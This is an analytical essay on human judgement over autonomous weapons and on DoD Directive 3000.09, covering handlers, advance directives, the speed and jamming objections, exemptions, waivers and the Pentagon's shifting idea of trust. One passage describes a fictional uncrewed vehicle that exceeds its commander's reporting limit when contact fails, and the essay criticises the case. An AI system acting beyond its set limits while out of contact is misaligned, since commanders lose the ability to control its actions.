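The tracing condition requires a person who knows the weapon well and expects to be held responsible for it. Wood develops a comparison with military dogs, which Roff and Danks also made, and proposes that each opaque or unpredictable AI system have a handler to fill this role. Officers would give their orders to the handler, who would judge whether the weapon can lawfully carry them out and halt the strike if the danger to civilians is too great.

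Long before a mission, the handler takes part in the system's training, learns what data it uses, and tries to trick or break it. After a mission he helps technicians find out what went wrong, and he has some say in retraining. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more than a technical explanation of each decision. Dog handlers cannot see inside a dog's mind, but they develop a sense of when it is likely to misbehave, and pilots and tank commanders often develop a similar sense about their machines.

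Wood also describes the limits of the comparison with dogs. Networked weapons can all share the same fault, whereas a dog's mistake affects only that dog. Handlers also have to learn different warning signs, because software makes mistakes due to bad data or enemy interference rather than fear or frenzy. Soldiers may also become too fond of their machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. To address this, he suggests keeping the handler with the same AI program while the army treats the vehicle that carries it as expendable.

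Software updates are a bigger problem for the handler model than Wood allows. Unlike a dog, a classifier can be retrained overnight, and the handler's instincts may then apply only to the old version. Handlers could relearn a weapon that changed once a year, but probably not one that changed every two weeks. Wood cites no experiment showing that a handler's "gut feelings" predict an AI system's errors. Long familiarity with a machine that usually works can also make people complacent, as happened with the Patriot's operators. The handler model's more reliable benefit may be organisational, since it gives one trained person the job of refusing.

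### Meaningful human command

Some machines act too fast for a handler to follow, and others act so slowly that nobody could keep paying attention. An undersea surveillance vehicle, for example, may do nothing of interest for weeks. In *Meaningful human command* (2023), Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for machines that will be out of contact or acting at inhuman speed. She models these on advance care directives, in which patients say which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

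The commander would write the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down the fast machines and speeding up the slow ones so that people could think about each decision. The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk, the legal obligations, and the responsibilities of the manufacturer and everyone else. It would also require the machine to keep records for later review. This is a much more demanding form of advance authorisation than specifying a target type, an area and a time limit. Devitt argues that any autonomous weapon that is justified ought to have a directive, but does not claim that any particular weapon is justified.

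The medical comparison has two weaknesses. A patient's directive concerns her own body, but a commander's directive may lead to the deaths of people who never agreed to it. Also, a doctor reading a directive can recognise a situation that the patient did not foresee, while a weapon can respond only to signs of trouble its software detects.

Hepworth and colleagues borrow Devitt's phrase but base their version on mission command. They illustrate it with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander puts concealment ahead of speed and wants to hear about any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the available detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends the commander a message that does not get through, then takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when he finds out.

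Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the detour served the commander's aim of saving the soldier. The example is less persuasive for a weapon than for an ambulance. Losing contact gave the vehicle more freedom, which is the opposite of what an abort rule does. If a munition worked the same way, an enemy could loosen its limits by jamming it, just when nobody could object. Hepworth and colleagues do want ethical and safety guardrails throughout the system's life. For a weapon, these would have to include some limits that no interpretation of the commander's aim could override. For example, the munition might be free to choose another route but not another kind of target.

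### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence crews already use a simple system for deciding how much freedom to fire a unit should have. Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in an opinion article for Blaze Media (2026) that the same system could govern autonomous weapons. A commander sets one of three statuses:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
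- **Weapons tight:** fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

"Weapons tight" and "weapons free" differ in how a unit treats unknown objects. If a boat approaches without any identifying signal, a unit under weapons tight must hold fire, while one under weapons free may shoot.

Thibeau would set the weapons control status according to how hard it is to tell targets from bystanders. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian traffic, he would allow an autonomous weapon to attack warships under weapons tight or weapons free. In central Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, he would require weapons hold, with a person authorising each attack. The commander who sets the status would be responsible for the consequences, as commanders already are with units of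 human soldiers. Thibeau argues that anyone who would not trust commanders with this decision should also object to the present system, since a badly chosen status already causes civilian deaths.

Under this proposal, officers would use vocabulary they already know, and investigators could find out who set the status and when. But the statuses only govern what a unit may do after it has identified an object. They don't make the identification more accurate. For a classifier, "positively identified" means a score above some threshold, and a commander who orders weapons tight may not know whether the engineers set that threshold at 90 or 99.9 per cent. The exception for self-defence, which was the Patriot crew's reason for firing when it killed the Tornado's airmen, also needs rewriting because an uncrewed weapon has nobody aboard to defend.

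Choosing the status by geography is also risky. The Taiwan Strait is a major shipping route in peacetime, so Thibeau's example depends on merchant ships having left by the time the commander chooses a permissive status. If any remain, the commander needs to know where they are.

### The objection from speed

A common objection to close human oversight is that people are too slow. If a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 900 metres per second, the missile will arrive in about 22 seconds. If twenty missiles arrive together and one operator considers them one at a time, the operator has about 1.1 seconds for each. The actual time is shorter, because the radar takes time to establish each track and the ship's own missiles or shells take time to reach their targets. If those steps take 10 seconds, about 0.6 seconds remain for each decision.

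More operators would help only a little. Five operators handling four missiles each would have at most 5.6 seconds per missile. Earlier detection would help more, but the ship would have to detect the twenty missiles 180 kilometres away to give one operator ten seconds for each. The curvature of the Earth would prevent the ship's own radar from detecting low-flying missiles at that distance.

This is a strong argument against separate approval of each shot, but it does not rule out other kinds of oversight. An officer could use most of the available time to make one decision about the whole group, or the captain could authorise the gun in advance after checking that no airliners were due. Devitt's argument for advance directives also relies on people deliberating earlier, since they cannot deliberate faster.

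The objection is much weaker for a munition that targets vehicles. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, and a munition circling above can follow it while the operator looks at the picture. Some targets are more urgent, such as a rocket launcher about to fire. Hepworth and colleagues argue more generally that direct human control removes the advantage of deciding faster than the enemy. But an army that waits 30 seconds before attacking a parked truck usually loses very little.

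An operator who supervises many munitions can still have too little time to assess each target, even if the targets are slow. If he supervises 30 munitions, and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, he receives three requests a minute and has 20 seconds for each. Adding operators or assigning him fewer munitions would give him more time, but either would reduce the savings in manpower that made the munitions attractive.

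### The objection from jamming

The other common objection is that the enemy will cut the link between the operator and the weapon. Approval of each attack and supervision with a veto both need a working link, and if the weapon must abort when it loses the link, the enemy can defeat the mission by jamming. Ukraine is the best place to test this objection, because both sides jam drones heavily and have looked for ways around the jamming.

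Most of the documented solutions keep a person in charge of choosing the target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports that AI helps Ukrainian drones recognise and track targets and navigate the last part of the flight. These systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. With last-mile guidance, the operator can choose a vehicle while the link still works, and the drone can continue towards it if jamming cuts the link near the target. The operator can then no longer call off the attack in the final seconds. Russia may be doing something similar with its long-range Shahed drones. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that upgraded versions carry a computer believed to allow target recognition and guidance under jamming.

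Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says can choose its own targets, appears to go further. Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine, according to Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) explains how it may navigate without satellites. Its software can compare its camera view with images stored on board, and a downward-facing laser sensor may help it match the shape of the terrain.

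Sources disagree on whether an operator can control the V2U in flight. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that intercepted drones lacked the communications parts an operator would need. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. But UNITED24 Media reports that operators can take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. Both accounts could be true if Russia has built several versions, or if crews leave out the SIM card for some missions. Like the Altius, the V2U might then be semi-autonomous on some flights and autonomous on others.

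Nearly all these reports originate with Ukrainian officials and analysts. Captured hardware can show that a drone had no radio, but not which targets its software selected or why. In June 2025, the month Ukraine described the V2U, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, was more sceptical of such drones in general. It wrote that they still needed an operator's guidance, for example to identify a target, and usually some communication with the operator. CSIS's findings about the V2U are some evidence that at least one type has since become able to operate without either, though they do not show how well it works.

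If the V2U does fly without a link, people can exercise judgement only before launch, when they choose the area and load the software. How well this works depends on what else is in the area. Calibre Defence, a trade publication, considers armoured vehicles and howitzers realistic targets for the drone because they look so different from anything else it is likely to see. But both armies often travel to and from the front in civilian vehicles, which the drone would struggle to identify as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in. A Russian commander who told it to attack only howitzers would miss most of that traffic. If he added cars and vans to the list, the drone could attack a family leaving the area, and nobody could call it off.

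## What does Directive 3000.09 require?

Under Directive 3000.09, an American military service could buy a drone like Russia's V2U, but it would have to convince senior officials that commanders could exercise enough human judgement over the drone's attacks, or persuade the deputy defence secretary to waive their review. Many other weapons with autonomous functions, including some that choose their own targets, do not need this review.

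### The text in force

President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a period that ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon appears to have published no new text by early December, so the January 2023 version is probably still in force. But officials may have finished a revision without releasing it, as they did with the targeting doctrine they approved in April.

Trump also ordered an annual review of the directive, which has never had a fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Annual changes could help the rules keep up with AI, but many weapons take longer than a year to develop, so a military service might get approval to develop a weapon under one version and then seek approval to field it under another. The order gives little indication of what will change. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the order's aim as ensuring that autonomous weapons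 respect the chain of command and operational authorities, which any plausible version of the directive would do.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define this phrase in the directive's glossary, which covers more than a dozen other terms.

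The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A person can provide this involvement by approving every shot, but so can a captain who checks that no airliners are due and then switches on an automatic gun. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", although officials and journalists often describe US policy that way.

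The US government defended the wording in 2018, in a working paper on human-machine interaction for the United Nations talks. It argued that "appropriate" has to be flexible because the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. It preferred "judgment" to "control" because an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the weapon recommends has control over every strike but exercises hardly any judgement. It added that a machine can sometimes carry out a person's intentions better by taking control away from them, as when an Air Force system takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and hands it back to the pilot.

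The campaign group Article 36 also considered reflexively pressing a button inadequate. But it wanted human control over each individual attack, while the American standard doesn't specify how much one decision can cover. A single decision could cover one missile or 30 munitions searching for targets over an afternoon.

### Duties that apply to every weapon

The directive covers armed platforms and guided munitions that can select targets automatically, whether or not they are lethal. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, and munitions that are unguided or steered by hand. Every weapon it covers must meet several requirements, even if no senior official reviews it.

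Directive 3000.09 requires testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. This applies to every purchasing route, including fast-track programmes. The tests, together with training and doctrine, should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and that failures will be rare and limited in their effects.

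The directive gives no figure for how rare unintended engagements must be. It leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to work overseen by the Pentagon's research chief. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is sensible, since a weapon that never fires is useless. But somebody still has to choose the acceptable level, and showing that a weapon meets a limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many trials without a failure.

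**Limits of time and place.** A weapon must complete its attacks within a period, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. For example, a munition given 30 minutes to find and attack tanks in a valley may attack without a radio link during that time. After that, it may continue only if an operator agrees, so it must stop if the enemy is jamming the link. An abort-on-lost-contact rule would be stricter, because it would end the mission as soon as the jamming began.

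The directive requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand. It must show them the system's status, which actions the system will perform and which they must perform themselves. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 without realising that one would fire lacked this knowledge. "Relevant personnel" must also be able to inspect and explain the technology and its data sources, but the directive does not specify who they are. For a trained classifier, they might be engineers far from the battlefield, and even they may struggle to explain a particular decision.

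**Deactivation.** Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but designers don't have to make a weapon recallable after launch unless it is operator-supervised, a category defined by that ability. For weapons that use AI, the department adds its five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The directive does not settle whether this excludes any AI munition that nobody can contact in flight, or whether a timer that disarms the warhead would be enough.

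**Training and use.** The services must certify that operators know what the weapon can do and where it fails, including when an enemy interferes with it. Commanders must use the weapon only in ways consistent with its testing and approval. If a drone is approved only for semi-autonomous use, a unit may not let it choose its own targets, even if the battle becomes hectic. This rule offers some protection against misuse of a drone like the Altius, which can operate in either mode, but it depends on commanders obeying and on someone finding out if they don't.

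### The senior review

Autonomous weapons outside four exempt categories also need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

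For a major programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", after engineers have matured the technology and reduced its main risks. Laboratories can therefore build and test prototypes before then without a review by the three officials. But fielding means putting a weapon into operational use by any route, so a service needs the second review before using a weapon in war, even if it calls the weapon a prototype.

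A flow chart in the directive helps officials decide whether a weapon needs the review. They work through these questions:

1. Is the weapon meant only for semi-autonomous use, or does an earlier senior approval already cover it?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks objects, not people, to defend a crewed platform or an occupied installation against urgent or overwhelming attacks?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks objects to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
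4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against objects?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process. Otherwise, the service needs the three officials' approval to proceed.

The service that wants the weapon largely answers these questions itself. It has to document its reasons for claiming an exemption. It can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice on whether a weapon needs a review, but it is not required to. The group, created in 2023, includes staff from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. It also helps the senior officials with their reviews.

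When a weapon does go to review, the officials check a list of criteria at each point:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate levels of it | The weapon, its controls, training and doctrine have demonstrated that they allow it |
| Time, area and other limits | The weapon is designed to respect them, or to stop or ask | No separate criterion |
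| Risks to people and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate criterion |
| Failures and tampering | The design reduces their likelihood and effects | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in the environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
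| Training and interface | No separate criterion | Both are adequate for trained operators |
| AI ethics | Plans exist | Use will be consistent with the principles |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

The two blanks under fielding are surprising. Officials examine how a weapon will avoid bystanders while it is still a design, but the fielding list has no separate item on whether it does so in practice. They would have to consider this under testing or compliance with the law of war. The gap matters most for a weapon the Pentagon buys ready-made. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon the department will develop and then field, which suggests that a finished product from abroad might need only the fielding review.

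Approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. A new version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially" either, so it is unclear whether retraining a classifier on pictures of snow would count. A service that retrains its drones every two weeks could make 26 changes in a year, none of them substantial, and end up with a weapon very different from the approved one.

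In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the whole process. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for a waiver, or require a review afterwards.

### What changed in 2023

The rewrite made the directive longer, from 15 pages to 24, without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons, as Breaking Defense reported. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the work, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", and that the directive banned no particular weapon (Breaking Defense was among those present). He wanted to clear up misunderstandings inside the Pentagon as well as outside it. Still, some of the differences from the Department of Defense's original text are more than clarifications:

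| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of testing and training | To "ensure" that the weapon functions as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Exemptions from senior review | Three | Four |
| Loss of communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not begin choosing targets | No separate rule |
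| AI | No separate rules | Ethical principles and tests of robustness |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

"Sufficient confidence" is a lower standard than "ensure", but it is more realistic, because no number of successful trials can ensure that a weapon will work.

Removing the 2012 rule on lost communications mainly means that designers of semi-autonomous drones no longer have an explicit instruction about jamming. The rule was a condition of the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, so a drone designed to choose new targets when jammed would have lost the exemption and gone to senior review. It would still go to senior review today, because the exemption does not cover a weapon meant to act autonomously in any mode.

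The change to the waiver is harder to assess. A separate provision, which the waiver does not cover, still requires each service to arrange a legal review of any weapon it buys or modifies. After a waiver, though, the three senior officials no longer have to verify that this review is complete.

### A crewed ship's missile defence

A new Navy gun like the Phalanx, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, would not need senior review. It would defend a ship with sailors on board against missiles that arrive within seconds, so the answer to the flow chart's second question would be yes. The Navy would still have to test the gun, train the crew and have lawyers examine it.

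This exemption is probably the easiest to justify, because the gun protects its operators and is unusually easy to test. But the exemption depends on what the designers intend the weapon to shoot at, not on what it might hit by mistake. A new version of the Patriot, built to defend an occupied air base against ballistic missiles with an operator watching, could also qualify. The Patriot killed three friendly airmen in 2003, so the best-known fatal accidents with this kind of technology involved a type of weapon that the directive exempts from senior review.

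Under the 2012 text, the same gun would have needed a senior review if the Navy had put it on a ship with nobody aboard. Since 2023, operator-supervised guns that defend deployed uncrewed vessels have had their own exemption from that review. An uncrewed fleet that could not defend itself would be of little use, but the reason for this exemption is weaker than for crewed ships. A crew accepts some danger to passing aircraft to save its own lives, whereas the Navy would be accepting it to save equipment. The operator, who may be hundreds of kilometres away, will also usually know less about nearby traffic than a crew looking out from the bridge.

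### A munition that hunts radars

Next, suppose the Air Force wants a munition like the Harpy, which searches an area without human supervision for a certain kind of radar.

The radar-seeking munition is not semi-autonomous, because its operator doesn't select a specific target group. The exemptions for defensive weapons don't apply, because no one supervises the munition and it isn't defending anything. Its warhead rules out the exemption for non-lethal force. It therefore needs the full senior review by the three officials. If it carried a jammer instead of a warhead, it could search for radars in the same way without that review.

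Before development, the officials would ask how the munition accounts for risks to non-targets. The Air Force would have to explain what happens if the enemy puts a radar on a hospital roof, or if a civilian ferry's radar resembles a military one. It might answer that commanders will use the munition only in areas they have checked, that its signal library excludes civilian radars, and that it disarms itself after two hours. Under the directive, the "concept of employment" counts as well as the design, so a careful plan for using the weapon can make up for some of what it cannot sense.

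Before fielding, tests would have to show that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly. This is essential for a weapon that targets radars, because an enemy can change their signals overnight. But adding new types of radar changes the target set, and a substantial change requires both reviews again. The Air Force would therefore want the first approval to cover a broad family of enemy radars, with a tested method for adding new ones, although officials would know less about what they were approving as the family grew broader.

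The munition could pass the review. The Air Force would find it hardest to show that a commander who chose the area an hour before the attack had exercised an appropriate level of judgement over it. The officials would have to decide this using the criteria in the table, because the directive gives no rule for it.

### A swarm and a scattered formation

The directive deals least well with a case from Just Security in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. At launch the swarm looks semi-autonomous because the commander has selected a specific target group.

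After the tanks scatter, officials could read the definition in two ways. One reading is that the commander selected those particular tanks, which remain selected wherever they go. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may identify and track targets, so on this reading the swarm may attack them one by one. The other reading is that the commander selected a formation, which no longer exists. A lone tank under a tree is then just an example of a type, and the software that picks it out is selecting a target.

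The directive's treatment of homing missiles suggests a way to decide, because it depends on whether the chosen targets are likely to be the only ones in the seeker's view. The swarm might meet a similar test if the tanks have moved a few hundred metres across an empty field, but almost certainly not if they have had time to drive ten kilometres in any direction, because the search area would then contain other vehicles. This extends the rule to a case it was not written for, but a commander can at least estimate whether other vehicles are likely to be in view.

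The category also matters less to the brigade than to the Pentagon, because it determines whether three senior officials looked at the swarm's software before the Army bought it. If the swarm destroys an enemy tank from a different formation, the commander may be content, and the attack would hardly be an unintended engagement. An attack on an allied tank would do the crew the same harm whether or not the weapon was classed as semi-autonomous.

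The Army would therefore do best to decide during design what the swarm does when its target group breaks up. It could keep the drones semi-autonomous by having them return or ask an operator to choose again. Or it could let them search for the scattered tanks and accept the senior review. Leaving the choice to the software's default settings is risky because the Army might learn only in combat whether the swarm is semi-autonomous.

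### Is the standard too vague?

Human Rights Watch and other campaigners object that the directive's word "appropriate" can mean almost anything. Two groups of officials could both follow the directive when examining the same munition for use in the same valley, yet one might accept a commander's authorisation before launch while the other insisted on approval of each attack.

The 2018 working paper responds that a fixed rule would fit some weapons badly. That is true of a rule requiring a person to approve every shot, which would cripple a ship's missile defence. The campaigners' preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", is not much more precise either. The law also relies on words such as "reasonable", but courts give them meaning by publishing decisions that later courts and lawyers can follow. The senior officials publish no decisions, so outsiders cannot learn what they have found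 appropriate in the past. The Pentagon could keep its flexibility and still describe a few hypothetical weapons, with the level of judgement each would need.

### Secret reviews and waivers

The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its reviews or say how many it has conducted. According to the Pentagon, no weapon had needed a review by 2019, seven years after the first directive. The rules may have worked, because the services did not want weapons that would have needed approval. The services may also have kept designs within the exemptions to avoid review, or interpreted the exemptions generously. The Pentagon's statement predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the current push for drones.

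The public can't know how many weapons the officials reviewed or how many they turned down, though an enemy would learn very little from those numbers. There is a better case for keeping details secret, since they could help an enemy as much as test reports could. Congress's defence committees do get an annual report on approvals, but that doesn't explain why the totals are kept from the public.

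Human Rights Watch criticised the waiver as a loophole as early as 2013. But a waiver would help if an enemy began a war with jamming that made remotely piloted drones unusable, because few commanders would want to wait for two rounds of signatures. The deputy secretary, a senior civilian, can also answer to Congress for the decision. A waiver removes only the senior review, so the duties on testing, interfaces and training remain. In an emergency, however, the people carrying out those duties would be rushed, and senior officials would not check their work. A provision posted by the Emerging Technology Observatory would have the Pentagon notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons, though an urgently needed weapon might be used in attacks before the notice arrived.

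A simpler weakness is that the directive is an internal policy. One deputy secretary signed it in 2012, another replaced it in 2023, and the present leadership can rewrite it or abolish the senior review.

### Software that runs the kill chain

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target and examines them largely one at a time. CSIS argues that this misses the most important change in warfare, which is that software increasingly connects the sensors, the choice of targets and the weapons. It proposes a new definition that would treat the software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, reaches a similar conclusion, calling the directive good and necessary but insufficient in scope and depth for current AI.

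Suppose a program searches satellite pictures for rocket launchers, ranks 60 of them, assigns a missile to each and drafts the orders. An officer approves the list in five minutes, or five seconds per target. Each missile then flies to coordinates that a person has approved, so it counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The program did nearly all the analysis, but the directive doesn't cover it because it fires nothing, and the 2023 text explicitly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

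One reasonable reply is that officials could treat the program and the missiles as one system without changing the wording, because the Pentagon's dictionary, on which the directive relies, defines a weapon system to include related equipment and services as well as the weapon itself. Another is that if the program sent its orders straight to the missiles with no officer involved, the combination would clearly select and engage targets by itself, making it an autonomous weapon under the present definition.

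Neither reply deals with the officer who has five seconds per target. The directive requires that an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon keep control over the decision to select targets, but it sets no minimum for the time or information he needs. A new definition might not fix this either. If it covered every program that helps to find targets, the three officials would have to review a large amount of software, much of it harmless, and would probably approve most of it without examining it. A narrower rule could require review when the software proposes targets faster than its users can check them, which testers could measure in an exercise.

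For now, such software is governed mainly by the Pentagon's general guidance for responsible AI, which is weaker than the directive. The director of a recent Government Accountability Office review told KJZZ that the department expects its staff to implement the 2021 memo containing the guidance's six tenets, but has not made it an instruction. Officials from four of the ten projects in that review said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

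## How has the Pentagon's idea of trust changed since 2012?

Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for approving autonomous weapons but does not explain what would make people trust them. The Pentagon has tried to explain that elsewhere, mostly in general AI policies. In 2012, the year the directive was first issued, the Defense Science Board said operators lacked trust because they did not expect autonomous functions to work as intended in every situation. By 2022 official policy treated trust as a product of testing, training and monitoring. The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 does not mention trust in its unclassified text. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 does, but it refers to the public's trust in the armed forces.

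### Five principles

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, spent 15 months drafting ethical principles for military AI, and the Pentagon adopted a version of them in February 2020. They apply to combat and to everything else the department does. JAIC's *A Closer Look*, from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which then coordinated the Pentagon's AI work, gives the wording of all five:

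- **Responsible:** personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant people understand the technology, and others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and testers check it within those uses for as long as it is in service.
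- **Governable:** engineers design the system to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

The principles mostly describe trustworthiness, though they don't mention trust. A commander who knows that a munition has passed its tests for hunting tanks in open country, and that someone can switch it off, has good reason to rely on it there but much less reason to rely on it in a town.

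The Pentagon made one change to the board's draft that matters for weapons. The board wanted human beings to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, according to a summary by ANSI (2019), an American standards body. The adopted version leaves out outcomes. An officer who launched a munition carefully and by the rules could therefore claim to have met the principle even if the munition hit a bus, though he might still be held responsible under other rules.

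Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the centre's director, said the Pentagon owed such principles to the American people and to its own troops. He also predicted, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, that the nation that successfully implemented AI principles would lead in AI for many years.

### "Warfighter trust"

Trust became an explicit goal in May 2021, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, signed a memorandum on an approach the Pentagon called Responsible AI. The memorandum reaffirmed the five principles and added six tenets for putting them into practice (Department of Defense, 2021). The tenets cover governance, purchasing, the armed forces' requirements for new systems, cooperation with industry and allies, the workforce, and "warfighter trust". Hicks wanted to build confidence among users, troops and the American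 public.

Under the tenet on warfighter trust, the Pentagon would educate and train troops and set up a testing framework with real-time monitoring, "algorithm confidence metrics" and user feedback. The result should be AI that is both "trusted and trustworthy". But Hicks also promised to "ensure" warfighter trust, even though good training ought to make soldiers trust a system less if it turns out to be poor.

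A confidence metric is a score, such as 0.9, that a classifier attaches to an identification. The score is helpful if about nine in ten of the vehicles identified as tanks with a score of 0.9 really are tanks, which testers can check on a range. In unfamiliar conditions, scores may stay high while accuracy falls, which can mislead the operator when he most needs a warning. Real-time monitoring has a similar limit, since it is fairly easy for software in a headquarters but very hard for a munition that is out of radio contact.

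Human control plays only a small part in this account of trust. The tenet does not mention people approving or vetoing attacks, although the principle of governability requires some way to switch a system off. Officials apparently expected soldiers to trust AI if they understood it and testers kept checking it. This view put the Pentagon in 2021 closer to the advocates of proven reliability than to the planners who insist on control.

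Hicks asked for a final plan within 150 days, by late October 2021. The Pentagon published its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which set out 64 efforts, in June 2022, about eight months late. The department named trust as its "desired end state" and reasoned that without trust, troops would not use AI effectively and the public would not support its use. The goal for operators was "justified confidence", which they would reach by becoming familiar and proficient with the systems. This is close to what psychologists call calibrated trust, and it improves on the goal of ensuring trust because only low confidence is justified in a poor system.

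### Speed first

Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 responds to a different danger, that the United States will adopt AI too slowly. In it, the Department of War (2026) declares that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a system does and what its designers or users intend, but Hegseth does not define the term.

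The strategy requires the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. If testers had to show that a new model made fewer than one serious error in 1,000 uses, they would need about 3,000 error-free trials, or 100 a day for 30 days. These models mostly write, plan and analyse, while small classifiers steer munitions. But Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven flagship projects, would use AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a mistake could also kill people.

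Hegseth mentions test and evaluation in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". The sentence could mean that testing is a blocker or that he wants to remove whatever is holding testing up. His cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office the previous May suggest the first reading. However, he also orders better simulation and continuous field experiments, so he does not oppose testing in general.

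He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. Much of Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, so the board might conceivably excuse an autonomous weapon from the senior review. But the strategy doesn't mention the directive, and under the directive only the deputy secretary can waive that review. The under secretary for research and engineering, who is to set up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

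The 2022 pathway aimed for trust, but the 2026 strategy measures use. Hegseth ordered metrics for how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and future funding will depend mainly on the results. Usage is easy to count, but Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust, and high usage could hide a good deal of distrust. For example, a staff officer may keep a targeting program open all day because his commander is tracking who uses it. The effect on missions is a better measure, provided someone counts the wrong strikes as well as the completed ones.

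Finally, Hegseth redefines "Responsible AI" under a heading that replaces "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". He wants models to answer truthfully, without ideological "tuning", and suppliers to place no limits on lawful military use. Truthfulness is a reasonable demand of software that gives advice. But the passage contains nothing about judgement, monitoring or switching a system off, and Hegseth ordered officials to align existing AI guidance with the strategy.

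### The case for moving faster

Slow adoption can also kill people. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the Pentagon has historically used too little AI. The Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion about autonomy in 2012. Ramos, the Ranger officer whose men fired on their own side, thought software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg, in the story NDTV carried, that more AI could help fix targeting errors. For instance, a program could check each target against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. If a military database lists a school as a barracks, delaying such a check leaves the mistake in place.

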